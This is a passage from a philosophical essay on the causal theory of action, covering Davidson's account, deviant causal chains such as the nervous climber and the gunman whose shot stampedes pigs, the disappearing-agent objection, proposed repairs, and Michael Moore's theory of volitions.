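# Volitions, Deviant Causal Chains and the Disappearing Agent

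## The causal theory of action and two objections to it

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to that person. A man who raises his arm to vote does something. If a friend tickles him in his sleep and his arm jerks upward, he has done nothing, even though the arm may follow the same path. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it.

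On the usual reading, the remainder is a further factor that the voter's movement has and the sleeper's lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports this reading along with some doubts about it. The reading assumes that an action consists of a movement plus something else, and a number of philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, think that no such breakdown will succeed.

Philosophers who accept that an action is a bodily movement plus something else have mostly looked for the additional element among the causes of the movement. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume found it in desires, volitions or acts of will. The most widespread answer today is the causal theory of action, on which a movement is an intentional action when mental states that give a reason for it cause it in the right way. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963. It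 faces two objections. The right states can cause the right movement by accident, and an account in which states cause movements may leave out the person who acts. Some philosophers have responded by returning to the older idea of an act of will.

### Reasons as causes

In 1963 the causal view was out of favour. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn the driver's intention, we see the arm-raising as signalling and understand it in terms of the rules and purposes of driving. Melden thought this was the whole explanation and that causes were irrelevant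 to it.

Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, that person has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty, a taste or a passing whim. Davidson called this attitude and belief together the primary reason. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Her primary reason "rationalizes" what she does, by which Davidson meant that from her point of view there was something to be said for doing it. The agent need not think the action worth doing. If a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint one day yields, the yen supplies his reason even if he never thought drinking it worthwhile.

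But someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting on that reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip. Suppose he went only for the haircut. Both reasons fit what he did, so fit alone cannot determine which one he acted on. Davidson's answer is that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and the desire for soda and its matching belief did not. Davidson's own example was a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will do it. To get from "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" to "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight", we have to add that the reason caused him to exercise.

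The difference matters most when one motive is more admirable than the other. Davidson imagined someone who poisons Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. This person may sincerely claim to have acted from the kinder motive and be wrong. That claim can be wrong only if there is a fact about which motive the person acted on, and the causal theorist can explain this as a fact about which motive caused the action.

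Davidson argued that causation is the best account of the "because", failing a satisfactory alternative. Philosophers now call this Davidson's Challenge to anyone who explains action without causes. Löhrer and Sehon, who think explanations of action cite goals and not causes, have tried to meet it. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even had it not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy, then she ate it for her health. On their view, these conditionals rest on the goal-directed structure of her action and not on any causal relation. The test works for Mary but looks fragile. If Larry craved a soda so strongly that he would have gone to Gus's even without needing a haircut, he may still have gone for the haircut, but the test would miss this. A causal theorist can say that the wish for a haircut caused him to go and the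 craving did not, but a defender of goals needs another way to distinguish the two motives.

Davidson also had to answer the arguments that had made the causal view look hopeless. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that an intention to signal is not logically distinct from an act of signalling, since nothing counts as intentional signalling without the intention. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. For example, nothing counts as sunburn unless exposure to the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate events.

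Another argument against the causal theory appealed to laws. Philosophers take from Hume the view that when one event causes another, a general law covers the case, and nobody has a strict law that leads from wants to deeds. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that this matters. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. No one would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. A law covers the two events under some other description, and for reasons and actions that description may be neurological or physical. This reply makes it harder for Davidson to explain later what the right kind of causing is.

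### One event under several descriptions

Davidson held that reasons cause actions, and that one action can be intentional under some descriptions but not others. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light is his reason for flipping the switch but not a reason for alerting the prowler, so the action is intentional under the first description and not under the last. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although they are the same man.

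Davidson concluded from this that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did is intentional under at least one description. He applied this test to three cases of spilled coffee. A man who means to spill his coffee acts intentionally. A man who means to spill what is in his cup, thinking it is tea, spills the coffee unintentionally, but the spilling is still his action because he meant to empty the cup. If someone jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not his action.

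People do many things by doing something else. The queen kills the king by pouring poison into his ear, and she pours the poison by moving her hand, but she does not move her hand by doing anything else. A basic action, such as raising an arm, is one that a person does without doing it by doing something else. Davidson called these actions "primitive" and thought they were all bodily movements, in a sense of "movement" broad enough to include standing fast and making a decision. One might object that the queen moves her hand by contracting her muscles, or even by making something happen in her brain. Davidson accepted that she does these things, but held that doing something that makes her hand move just *is* moving her hand, and that no earlier action causes her to move it.

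He applied the same reasoning to an action's effects. Once the queen has moved her hand so that the poison runs out, she has nothing more to do, and the poison only has to work. Her killing the king is therefore the same event as her moving her hand, described by its result. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that Alvin Goldman instead treated alerting the prowler as a separate action, generated by flipping the switch. On both views, there are basic actions from which consequences follow, and an accident can affect either the basic action or its consequences.

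### The schema and its last clause

Davidson's theory of 1963 had no separate place for intentions. He took the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" to name no state of James at all, and to be only a way of redescribing his churchgoing by its reason. He later changed his mind, because a person may intend to build a squirrel house and never do a thing about it, and then there is no action for the phrase to redescribe. Michael Bratman pressed the point from another side. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, and still not stir until he actually intends to go. Most causal theorists now put an intention in the middle. David Velleman gave the result its usual name, the standard story: desire and belief cause an intention, which causes the movement. In either version the theory has the same form:

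*Movement M is an intentional action if and only if mental states S cause M in the right way.*

Here S stands for the states that give the agent's reason for M, with or without the intention. Without its last four words, the schema is false. We can construct a counterexample by supposing that S causes M by a freakish route. Philosophers call such a route a deviant, or wayward, causal chain.

Davidson supplied the best-known case himself. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Yet he had a reason to loosen his hold, and the desire and belief that made up that reason caused the loosening. His case differs from that of a climber who intentionally drops his partner only in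 how the desire and belief caused the loosening.

Requiring an intention does not help much. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, observes that one can easily retell the story so that the climber forms a proximal intention, an intention to let go now, before he loses control of his hands. Davidson anticipated this problem, writing that even if the belief and the want produce a further want to loosen the hold, one still has to ask how the further want loosened it.

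The other standard case, which Davidson credited to Daniel Bennett, involves a gunman who shoots at a man and misses badly. The noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman wanted the man dead, fired in order to kill him, and caused his death by firing. Davidson said only that this causal route throws doubt on whether the killing was intentional. Keil is firmer, and it is hard to disagree with him. He argues that the gunman wanted the victim's death but not *this* death, and that he cannot have intentionally startled a herd he had not noticed.

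The accident occurs at a different point in each story. The gunman intentionally pulls a trigger and shoots at somebody, and the accident comes between this action and its result. In such cases of consequential deviance, the agent acts but does not bring about the result intentionally. The climber's accident comes earlier, between his mental states and the movement of his hands. This is basic deviance, and here there is no action, because the loosening is not intentional under any description. Other writers have drawn roughly the same distinction under other names, including "primary" and "secondary" deviance.

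Consequential deviance can occur inside the body, so the skin does not separate it from basic deviance. Keil quotes an example from Stoecker in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that turns out to be useless. He does it so clumsily that the needle hurts him badly. The pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures the nausea. The deviant part of the causal chain is inside his body, but he gave himself the injection intentionally, so the deviance is consequential, as in the case of the pigs.

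One kind of deviance is also a more serious problem for the theory than the other. Both stories are counterexamples to a causal account of doing some particular thing intentionally, such as killing a man. But as Keil points out, the gunman is not a counterexample to an account of acting intentionally at all, since he does act. The climber is a counterexample to that account too. He also brings back Wittgenstein's question, because the theory was meant to supply the difference between his hands opening and another climber's opening his hands.

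Adding "in the right way" excludes both cases, but the causal theorist still has to say which ways are right. If "right" means the way in which reasons produce intentional actions, the definition is circular. The physical facts do not seem to supply the distinction either, since nervousness loosens a grip as lawfully as a decision does. Keil compares the side effects of a medicine, which are chemically like any other effects and are set apart by the fact that nobody wanted them.

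Davidson at first hoped to do better. In a footnote to the 1963 paper, he looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later he wrote "I despair of spelling out" the way in which attitudes must cause actions. His reason goes back to the reply about laws. A complete statement of the right way would amount to a law that people with certain attitudes, in certain conditions, always act in a certain way, and he held that there are no strict laws in the vocabulary of belief and desire. He did not think this forced him to give up the causal theory. Actions may be events with the right sort of cause even if nobody can define that sort. The failure is more serious for philosophers who wanted to define action in simpler terms, and they have tried to specify the right way by appeal to plans, feedback and the nearness of the cause.

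### The disappearing agent

The second objection, known as the disappearing-agent objection, is that a theory meant to explain what it is for someone to act leaves out the person who acts. In the standard story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. Each of these is a state or an event, and they are related only as cause and effect. The person does nothing, and seems to be merely the place where these states and events occur. Melden raised the objection before Davidson wrote, when he said that an agent who faces the web of causes in which desires and movements occur is a "helpless victim" of it. Velleman later gave a new version of it by asking about people who disown the motives that move them.

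Critics press this objection even when the causal chain is normal, which distinguishes it from the deviance objection. The two are easy to confuse because both hold that the causal theorist wrongly counts something that happened to a person as an action. Suppose the driver sees his turn coming, wants and intends to signal, and his arm goes up smoothly for just that reason, with no nerves or pigs intervening. The critic still asks where in this sequence the driver comes in. That question would remain even if Davidson had managed to spell out the right way in full.

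Davidson suggested that Melden's worry, that having a cause turns an action into a mere happening, may rest on the assumption that every cause needs a causer. On that assumption, we ask who caused the driver's action. If the driver did, we must ask what caused his causing it, and so on without end, and if he did not, he is a victim. Davidson replied that some causes have no agents, and that among them are states of persons which, because they are reasons as well as causes, make certain events free and intentional actions. This blocks the inference from "it had a cause" to "he was helpless", but it is less clear that it answers the objection. The climber's desire and belief were also both reasons and causes, yet he was helpless, so it cannot be enough that a person's own reasons cause the movement. The causal theorist will answer that when the reasons cause it in the right way, their causing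 it is what the person's acting consists in. The critic denies this, and the 1963 paper does not settle who is right.

### Volitions

Descartes and Hobbes could have said that the climber wanted to be rid of his partner but never *willed* his hands to open. A volition is an act or event of willing, directed at doing something now, unlike a desire, which may come to nothing, or an intention to do something next week. Volitionism is the family of views on which bodily action depends on a volition. Davidson rejected it and hoped to explain action without "mysterious acts of the will". There are also standing worries about whether each act of will would need another before it, and about the results of laboratory experiments on the timing of willing. Volitionism is still attractive because a volition comes between the climber's reasons and the movement of his hands, where the causal chain went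 wrong, and because willing looks like something that a person does.

Some volitionists think volitions are executive, meaning that a volition is the last mental cause before movement in an ordinary chain of causes. Others think volitions are intrinsic, meaning that a volition is an act by its own nature, regardless of what, if anything, caused it.

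## Repairing the causal theory without volitions

A causal theorist who wants to do without volitions has to spell out "in the right way" using beliefs, desires and intentions, together with conditions on how these cause a movement. John Bishop, whose *Natural Agency* (1989) contains one of the fullest attempts, required that the conditions avoid "any reference to actions, agent-causation, exercises of control, and the like", since a causal theorist sets out to explain these things. Davidson's climber is so unnerved by the thought of dropping his partner that his hands open. Without Bishop's restriction, a theorist could exclude this case simply by requiring that an agent have control, which the climber has lost.

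### Plans

Adding an intention to the causal theory's conditions does not rule out the climber case, since the intention may be what unnerves him. In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill pairs Davidson's example with one from Harry Frankfurt that already includes an intention. A man at a party intends to spill his drink to signal the start of a robbery. When the time comes, nervousness makes his hands tremble and the drink spills. His intention led to the spilling, but he did not spill the drink intentionally.

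A causal theorist can include the agent's plan in the intention. People usually intend to reach an end by some means, so the theorist might require that the result come about at least roughly as the agent planned. David Armstrong proposed that the causal chain must follow the pattern of the agent's practical reasoning. Bennett's gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and that the bullet would hit and kill his victim. The pigs had no place in this reasoning, so he did not kill the man intentionally. Jerome Shaffer applied a similar condition to Roderick Chisholm's case of a man who wants to kill his uncle, drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. According to Shaffer, anyone who brings about an end intentionally must also bring about the means intentionally, and the driver did not.

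It is hard to say how close the match must be. Keil points out that events never follow a plan exactly, because a plan leaves out most of what will happen. In Carl Ginet's example, a goalkeeper slightly deflects a footballer's shot, but the ball still goes in, and the footballer has scored intentionally. Ginet asked only that the agent not be "too lucky". Christoph Lumer proposed asking whether an agent who had known about the complication in advance would have gone ahead in the same way or changed his plan. The footballer would have taken the same shot. The gunman case is harder for Lumer, because a gunman who knew that the pigs would trample his victim might well have fired exactly as he did. Lumer would have to say that this gunman moves in the same way but has a new plan.

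Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, rejects plan matching altogether. He argues that the original gunman intended only to shoot his victim dead, and that a philosopher who gives him a plan to do it by hitting the man in the chest has changed the example instead of answering it. This seems too quick, because it is hard to see how the gunman could have aimed without some idea of how his shot would kill. Di Nucci also argues that a new accident can be built around any plan. Suppose the bullet hits the victim in the chest, but a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks him onto a knife that kills him. If we add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill him, another accident will fit the longer plan, and eventually the plan contains more detail than any real agent has in mind.

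In Di Nucci's best case, Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet kills her exactly as he intended, but only because an invisible superhero took hold of it halfway and steered it to the spot. Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not kill Jen, and he uses the case against an analysis that Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published in 1994. They can answer that their analysis requires more than a match with the plan. The agent's route to success must also be reliable, and its reliability must depend on the agent's own control over whether he succeeds. Ian does not meet this condition, because his success depended on the superhero. But "control" is one of the words that Bishop wanted to keep out, and Di Nucci counts its return as a point in his own favour.

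Plan matching may help with pigs and bullets, but it does little for the climber. He meant his hands to open, and they did. Ralf Stoecker observed that the climber had no expectations about what would set off the loosening, and therefore no false ones. Most people have no plan for how to open their hands. Davidson introduced the climber in his 1973 essay *Freedom to Act*, where he said he was not sure whether the trouble with the pigs could be overcome, but thought the trouble with "lunatic internal causal chains" was insurmountable.

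### Closing the gap before the movement

In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle distinguished a prior intention, formed before acting, from an intention in action, present while the person acts. He held that both refer to themselves. A woman who intends to raise her arm intends that her arm go up because of this very intention, so if a friend happens to lift it at that moment, her intention is not satisfied. Searle's condition therefore excludes cases in which something else causes the right movement, but not the climber's case, in which his intention unnerves him and so causes his hands to open.

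Searle therefore added that the intention must be continuously effective "under its Intentional aspects", meaning that what it is an intention to do must make a difference at every stage. Keil mocks this by imagining the rifleman watching the pigs and resolving to give his next intention more causal power. Once the bullet has left the gun, nothing the rifleman intends can affect it, and this is true of good shots too. The climber may go on intending to let go while his fingers slip, so the intention's persistence cannot be enough. The phrase about intentional aspects has to exclude his case, and it needs explaining.

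Myles Brand took a more direct approach. He held that a movement is an action only if a proximal intention directly sets off the physiological chain that ends in the movement. The climber's nervousness comes between his intention and the loosening, so the loosening is not an action. In Mele's version, acquiring a proximal intention normally initiates the sending of motor signals to the right muscles. Michael Moore puts a volition at the same place in the chain.

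Bishop doubted that proximate causes exist. If a process is continuous, there are further stages between any two of its stages, so the idea of a next event makes no more sense than the idea of the next point on a line. Brand could reply that he forbids only certain kinds of intervening event. But then, as Keil says, he must specify which kinds, and that was the original question. Bishop also considered Dorothy Mitchell's proposal that a person's intention accompanies the movement it causes, leaving no time for anything to go wrong. He saw no reason why such an intention could not, "at the very last minute", make someone move involuntarily in just the way intended.

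Mele himself supplied a harder case when he went through the points at which nervousness could interfere with the climber. The intention may fail to produce motor signals, or the signals may never reach his muscles, and in both cases nervousness loosens his grip instead. But suppose the signals do arrive and his fingers start to open. Feeling them move unnerves him, and he loses his grip. Here the intention caused the beginning of the movement as directly as Brand requires. Mele answers that the rest of the movement was not a "direct ballistic continuation" of what the intention started, and that the climber was not guiding it. This seems right, but it means a movement can begin in the right way and still not be an action.

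Magill agrees with Brand that the climber and the man at the party are unnerved by their awareness of what they are about to do, but disagrees about the remedy. An intention that took effect instantly would leave no time for such awareness, but Magill doubts that it could then count as a reason, because a reason recommends an action while the person can still decline it. A defender of the standard story can reply that the desire and belief supply the reason, and that the proximal intention only puts it into effect. Magill suggests that the right cause is instead a mechanism that responds to a person's attitudes in ways shaped by training and habit, and whose workings the person is not directly aware of. Since people cannot become nervous about a process they are unaware of, this solves the climber case, but not cases in which someone else tampers with the mechanism.

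### Sensitivity to the content of the intention

Christopher Peacocke, in 1979, and then Bishop tried to say what it is for an intention to cause a movement because of its content. They required the movement to depend on the content in detail, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, he would have moved in a correspondingly different way. A climber who lets go intentionally meets this condition. If he had intended to open only his left hand, only his left hand would have opened. If the rope had been stickier and he had noticed, he would have spread his fingers wider to release it. The nervous climber does not meet the condition. His nerves would have slackened his grip in much the same way whatever he intended to do with his hands, and if the rope had been sticky, that might not have been enough to release it.

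Markus Schlosser has a simpler version, on which the climber's intention does not cause the loosening in virtue of its content because a state of nervousness, which has no content, comes in between. Di Nucci has a good reply. The climber becomes nervous because he intends to drop a man. If he had intended to have a drink after the climb, he would have stayed calm and kept hold of the rope, so the content does help to explain the loosening. But this kind of dependence is crude. Di Nucci shows only that a murderous intention leads to nerves and a harmless one does not, whereas Peacocke and Bishop's condition requires the climber's nervousness to differ depending on whether he intends to open his left hand or his right.

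Torbjörn Tännsjö raised the opposite objection to Schlosser. When someone kicks a ball, the leg makes many small movements that the intention to kick does not specify, yet they seem to be parts of an intentional action. A causal theorist may reply that these movements are not intentional under their own descriptions, just as Davidson's man does not intentionally alert the prowler. Another answer is that something more detailed than an intention guides the leg. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (Chen 2026) examines one candidate, the motor system's representation of a movement.

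Keil declines to discuss the sensitivity condition at length because he thinks it goes beyond the resources of Davidson's theory. Davidson treats causation as a relation between particular events, however they are described, while the sensitivity condition concerns what would have happened if the content of the intention had been different. This is a fair point about Davidson's version, but a causal theorist need not share his view of causation. Keil also objects that a deliberating agent cannot know how he would have moved if he had intended something else. It is not clear why he would need to know, since the condition is about what makes a movement an action, and a person can act without being able to verify that it is met. Keil himself separates what makes a movement an action from what anyone can verify when he defends his own view against cases of deviance that nobody ever detects.

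A climber's nervousness could still be so finely tuned that his left hand shakes open when he intends to open it, and so on for every variation in what he intends. He meets the sensitivity condition, and it is no longer obvious that he fails to act. If his nervousness carries out whatever he intends, it has the same function as motor nerves in other people. He may still be unable to stop once his hands have begun to open.

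### Guidance

Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that causal theorists examine what came before a movement, when they should ask "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance". On his account, behaviour is purposive when some mechanism would adjust its course to compensate for interference. Purposive behaviour is an action when the person guides it, and not merely some mechanism inside the person. Our pupils widen when the light fades, and this is purposive, but it is not an action because we do not guide it.

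Correction need not take place. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He is content with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The nervous climber could not tighten his fingers even if he changed his mind as they slipped, so Frankfurt's condition excludes him. It also excludes the man at the party, as well as Mele's climber whose fingers start to open in the normal way before his nerves take over.

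Frankfurt did not mean this as a repair, since he denied that guidance depends on what came before the movement. Causal theorists such as Irving Thalberg and Mele adopted the idea anyway, holding that the intention sustains and guides the movement. Mele argued from Frankfurt's own example that a driver who is satisfied with his speed must have some desire or intention about it. Normally he coasts because he wants to and would not coast otherwise, and it is natural to read this "because" as causal.

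Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that the driver may have an intention to coast. The driver may instead intend simply to get home, and let the car roll because its rolling doesn't threaten this. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's argument that if a bystander fails to jump in and save a drowning child, this is because she did not form an intention to jump in, not because she formed an intention to stay out. If coasting is the omission of steering and braking, then the driver's lack of an intention to steer or brake likewise explains more than any intention the driver has.

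Di Nucci may be right that the driver needs no intention to coast. But he allows that the driver's readiness to intervene may depend on an intention to get home, which is a mental state. He has undermined Davidson's requirement that the agent's reason include a belief about what the agent does, in this case coasting, but a causal theorist can give up that requirement and still hold that intentions guide action.

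A more serious difficulty is that guidance may be too easy to have. Suppose that Ian's bullet flies straight, so the superhero never has to correct it. Like the driver, the superhero was ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci accepts that both Ian and the superhero may have guided the bullet and killed Jen intentionally, and he points out that the superhero could easily have saved her. That is a good reason to blame the superhero for letting her die, but a weaker reason to say that the superhero killed her. So readiness to correct is not enough, and a causal theorist can add the obvious requirement that the agent's intention must also have produced the movement.

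### Chains that run through a second agent

If we combine the last two repairs, an action is a movement that is caused by an intention, varies with the intention's content, and stays open to correction. Peacocke saw that such a movement might still not be the agent's action. He imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from his brain and then stimulates his nerves to produce the intended movement. The movement is sensitive to the intention, because the neurophysiologist would have produced a different one if the patient had intended something different. Yet it seems that the neurophysiologist, not the patient, has moved the patient's arm. Bishop used the term "heteromesial" for causal chains that run through another person's intentional action.

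Peacocke's solution was to stipulate that the chain must not run through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this is arbitrary, using a case of Bishop's in which an assistant acts as a piece of nerve by holding together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The patient's movements now depend on what the assistant intentionally does, but the patient still seems to perform them.

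Bishop thought he could separate the cases by following the feedback. When a person moves, information about the position of the limbs and the state of the muscles normally returns to the person's brain. The assistant's wires let it through, whereas in Peacocke's case only the neurophysiologist receives it, if anyone does. Bishop's final analysis of basic action therefore has these conditions:

*Someone performs a basic action when a basic intention to do it causes the matching behaviour through a mechanism that meets the sensitivity condition and, if this mechanism involves feedback, the feedback returns to that person's central mental processes if it returns to anyone's.*

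He called this the "Final Breakthrough". *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* offers two counterexamples. In the first, the neurophysiologist passes the feedback on to the patient. If Bishop accepts an assistant who connects the patient's brain to his muscles, he has no reason to reject one who connects the muscles back to the brain. The patient then meets every condition, although the neurophysiologist still works his arm. In the second, the patient gets visual feedback from mirrors and fake images, and happens to move in the way he intended. An experiment that T. I. Nielsen published in 1963 makes this second case more plausible. People who unknowingly watched someone else's hand moving in step with their own came to believe strongly that it was theirs.

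Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself. But then he would have to say how a movement must cause a person's perception of it, which raises the problem of deviance again. For example, David Lewis described a scene that happens to cause a hallucination matching it exactly, so that the person has an accurate visual experience of the scene without seeing it.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, instead uses the second agent's intentions to distinguish undermining an agent from enabling one. A second agent undermines the first one's agency by stepping in to guarantee an outcome that he or she intends. A device that replaces damaged tissue merely enables the first agent to act, because it has no aims of its own. On this view the second agent need not be present. If a surgeon implants a device and programs it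 to carry out the surgeon's intentions, it undermines the patient's agency just as the surgeon would. Buckareff argues that an exercise of intentional agency must start with an intention that arises within the agent in response to reasons, and that the agent must guide the process until the intention is carried out.

Buckareff applies this to an argument about free will by Derk Pereboom. In Pereboom's example, neuroscientists press a button that makes a man named Plum reason more selfishly, so that he decides to murder Ms. White. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible, and that nobody else would be responsible either if prior causes settled all our decisions. Buckareff replies that Plum has not made a decision, because the process ran through the neuroscientists' intentions, so nothing follows from his case about people whose decisions have ordinary causes. But Plum's case differs from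 that of Peacocke's patient, who contributes nothing after forming his intention. In Pereboom's version the neuroscientists press the button just before Plum starts to deliberate, and he then does the reasoning with his altered motives. One can therefore think that Plum is a victim and still think that he decides. Magill uses the term "quasi-acting" for an intermediate case, where an intervener makes a person's mechanism respond to a motive that it would not have responded to, given his training and habits.

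The case of a helpful neurophysiologist is also hard to classify. Bishop held that even if the neurophysiologist adopts a policy of always matching the patient's intentions, it remains wholly up to him how the patient's body moves. Buckareff holds that neuroscientists who have pledged always to serve Plum's goals would be like a reliable prosthetic and would share responsibility with him. It is not obvious how such a policy differs from such a pledge.

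Something like the assistant's wires now exists. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, discusses devices that translate a user's brain activity into commands for a machine. A paralysed patient with 96 microelectrodes in her motor cortex reported that she could control a robotic arm "automatically", without giving it mental commands. Yashin admits that the evidence consists of users' reports. But if they are right, users can perform basic actions through a machine, and basic deviance can occur in the machine, wholly outside the body. He compares two imaginary interfaces that work equally well but whose occasional malfunctions have different sources, and argues that only one of them produces a deviant chain. He thinks the difference depends on where we draw the boundary of the system that enables the person to act.

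Yashin favours accounts based on reliability, which have the advantage of applying to machines. Berent Enç had proposed that intentions must lead to movements in the way evolution gave them the function of doing, but a surgeon's implant has no evolutionary history. On Joshua Shepherd's account, the path from intention to outcome must produce similar results regularly enough in similar circumstances. The climber seems to fail this test, since on another day his nerves might make him cling to the rope. But if he were so timid that he dropped the rope every time he thought of dropping it, the path would be perfectly regular. The causal theorist would then have to consider the climber's other intentions too, and say that this mechanism could not carry out an intention to let go slowly. So reliability has to be combined with sensitivity. Reliability also does not remove the need for something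 like Buckareff's condition, since a conscientious neurophysiologist may be as dependable as a wire.

### Reasons for not trying

Davidson had general reasons for his pessimism. In *Freedom to Act* he argued that a causal analysis of intentional action, an analysis of the freedom to act as a causal power, and a law stating when people act intentionally all succeed or fail together, and he thought that they fail. His example was a law proposed by Paul Churchland, which says roughly that if someone wants something, believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and is able to perform the action and knows how, then he performs it. Davidson replied that all this can be true of a person who never puts the want and the belief together, and so does nothing. Wanting to do something may also lead to doing it by a deviant route. Any law that excluded every such case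 would have to include caveats as vague as "in the right way". He also thought that if we could state the conditions in full, we would no longer need to mention causes, and he called the mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance".

This may ask too much of an analysis. The conditions of Peacocke, Bishop and Frankfurt apply to movements that a person's attitudes have already caused. They do not imply that everyone with those attitudes will move, so stating them does not amount to claiming to predict behaviour from wants. Davidson could still object that the repairs use loose words. Bishop asks for a "suitable" pattern of dependence, and Mele and Moser for "suitably reliable" control, and nobody has shown how to replace these words with exact ones.

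Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave the matter to scientists, because a complete account of how wants and beliefs lead to action would need a great deal of neurophysiology, and he thought it unfair to demand that of a philosophical analysis. Armstrong compared the climber to a computer that produces the right output because of an internal fault. Keil objects that neurophysiologists cannot begin until someone has said which chains are deviant, which physiology alone does not show. Once we have sorted the cases in ordinary terms, their physical causes may have nothing in common.

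Mele's work gives Goldman some help. He imagines agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything interferes with the normal process of guidance. Such agents could never be in the climber's position, because nervousness would stop their movement altogether. Mele does not claim that human beings are like this. Keil grants that if we were, science might settle cases of basic deviance, but he denies that it could settle the case of the pigs, where the gunman's brain and muscles work perfectly. Davidson and many others have thought the climber harder to deal with than the pigs, but Keil thinks the pigs are harder, at least for anyone who wants an answer in physical terms.

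Keil's own reason for siding with Davidson is that the world is more detailed than any plan. He compares an intention to a novel. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, whereas a real woman either has one or does not. The gunman's intention to kill neither included nor excluded death by pigs, because he had not thought of them. The chain therefore does not deviate from anything in his prior intention. He can say only afterwards that he did not mean to do it like that. Keil concludes that a deviant chain deviates from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as the agent specifies it in retrospect. He calls this bad news for the causal theorist, who can appeal only to the attitudes that caused the movement, which the agent had beforehand.

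Keil's proposal may be less damaging to the causal theory than it seems. Keil has to explain why the gunman cannot say whatever he likes afterwards. His answer is that the gunman's state of mind while deliberating already fixed what he would have said if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs. If so, what the gunman would have said depended on a prior mental state, and a causal theorist can appeal to such states. The proposal also doesn't help much with the climber. The gunman can disown the way in which he killed his victim, but a callous climber might be content with how his hands came to open, even though he did not open them.

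Di Nucci recommends that we stop repairing the causal theory and explain action by control. He says that all the deviant cases seem deviant because someone lacks control, as the climber does over his hands and the gunman does over the pigs. He argues that if control is necessary for action, then a movement's mental causes cannot be sufficient to make it an action, and the causal theory is false. He concedes that this does not follow directly, since a causal theorist may be able to explain control in causal terms. His case therefore depends on the repairs failing, and he considers only some of them. He discusses Mele and Moser's action plans and Schlosser's appeal to content, but not the detailed dependence that Bishop required.

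Di Nucci's alternative also needs some of the same work. He adopts Frankfurt's idea of guidance and accepts that causal mechanisms may make it up. But *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* gives no full account of guidance, and suggests only that it might be understood in terms of dispositions or of a mechanism that responds to reasons. Frankfurt distinguished a person's guidance of a movement from guidance by a mechanism in the person, as when the pupils adjust to the light. Anyone who explains action by control has to explain this difference. The causal theorist answers that a person guides a movement when his own intention controls the corrections to it. Di Nucci needs another answer, because he rejects intentions as the defining causes of action.

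## Volitions as the last mental cause before movement

Brand and Mele held that a proximal intention starts the movement. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore also accepts the causal theory, but he thinks that the last mental cause before any bodily action is a volition. He came to the subject through criminal law, which in general punishes people only for voluntary acts. To explain this requirement, he revived the theory of the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who understood an act as a bodily movement caused by the will. Moore's *Act and Crime* (1993) argues that actions are bodily movements caused by volitions that have those movements as their object. More precisely, as *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* explains, the basic act for Moore is the volition's causing of the movement, and the movement is only part of it.

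### Moore's theory

Moore's volition is a kind of intention. Suppose a man wants a haircut and believes that the barber will give him one. Moore holds that before the man goes into the shop, he must also form a "bare" intention to go in, a state that is neither a desire nor a belief nor a combination of the two. This intention does not specify any movement of the legs, whereas a volition is a bare intention to make one of the simplest bodily motions that the person knows how to make, such as moving a foot forward. The man's intention to go into the shop executes his desire and belief, and his volitions are executive because they execute that intention.

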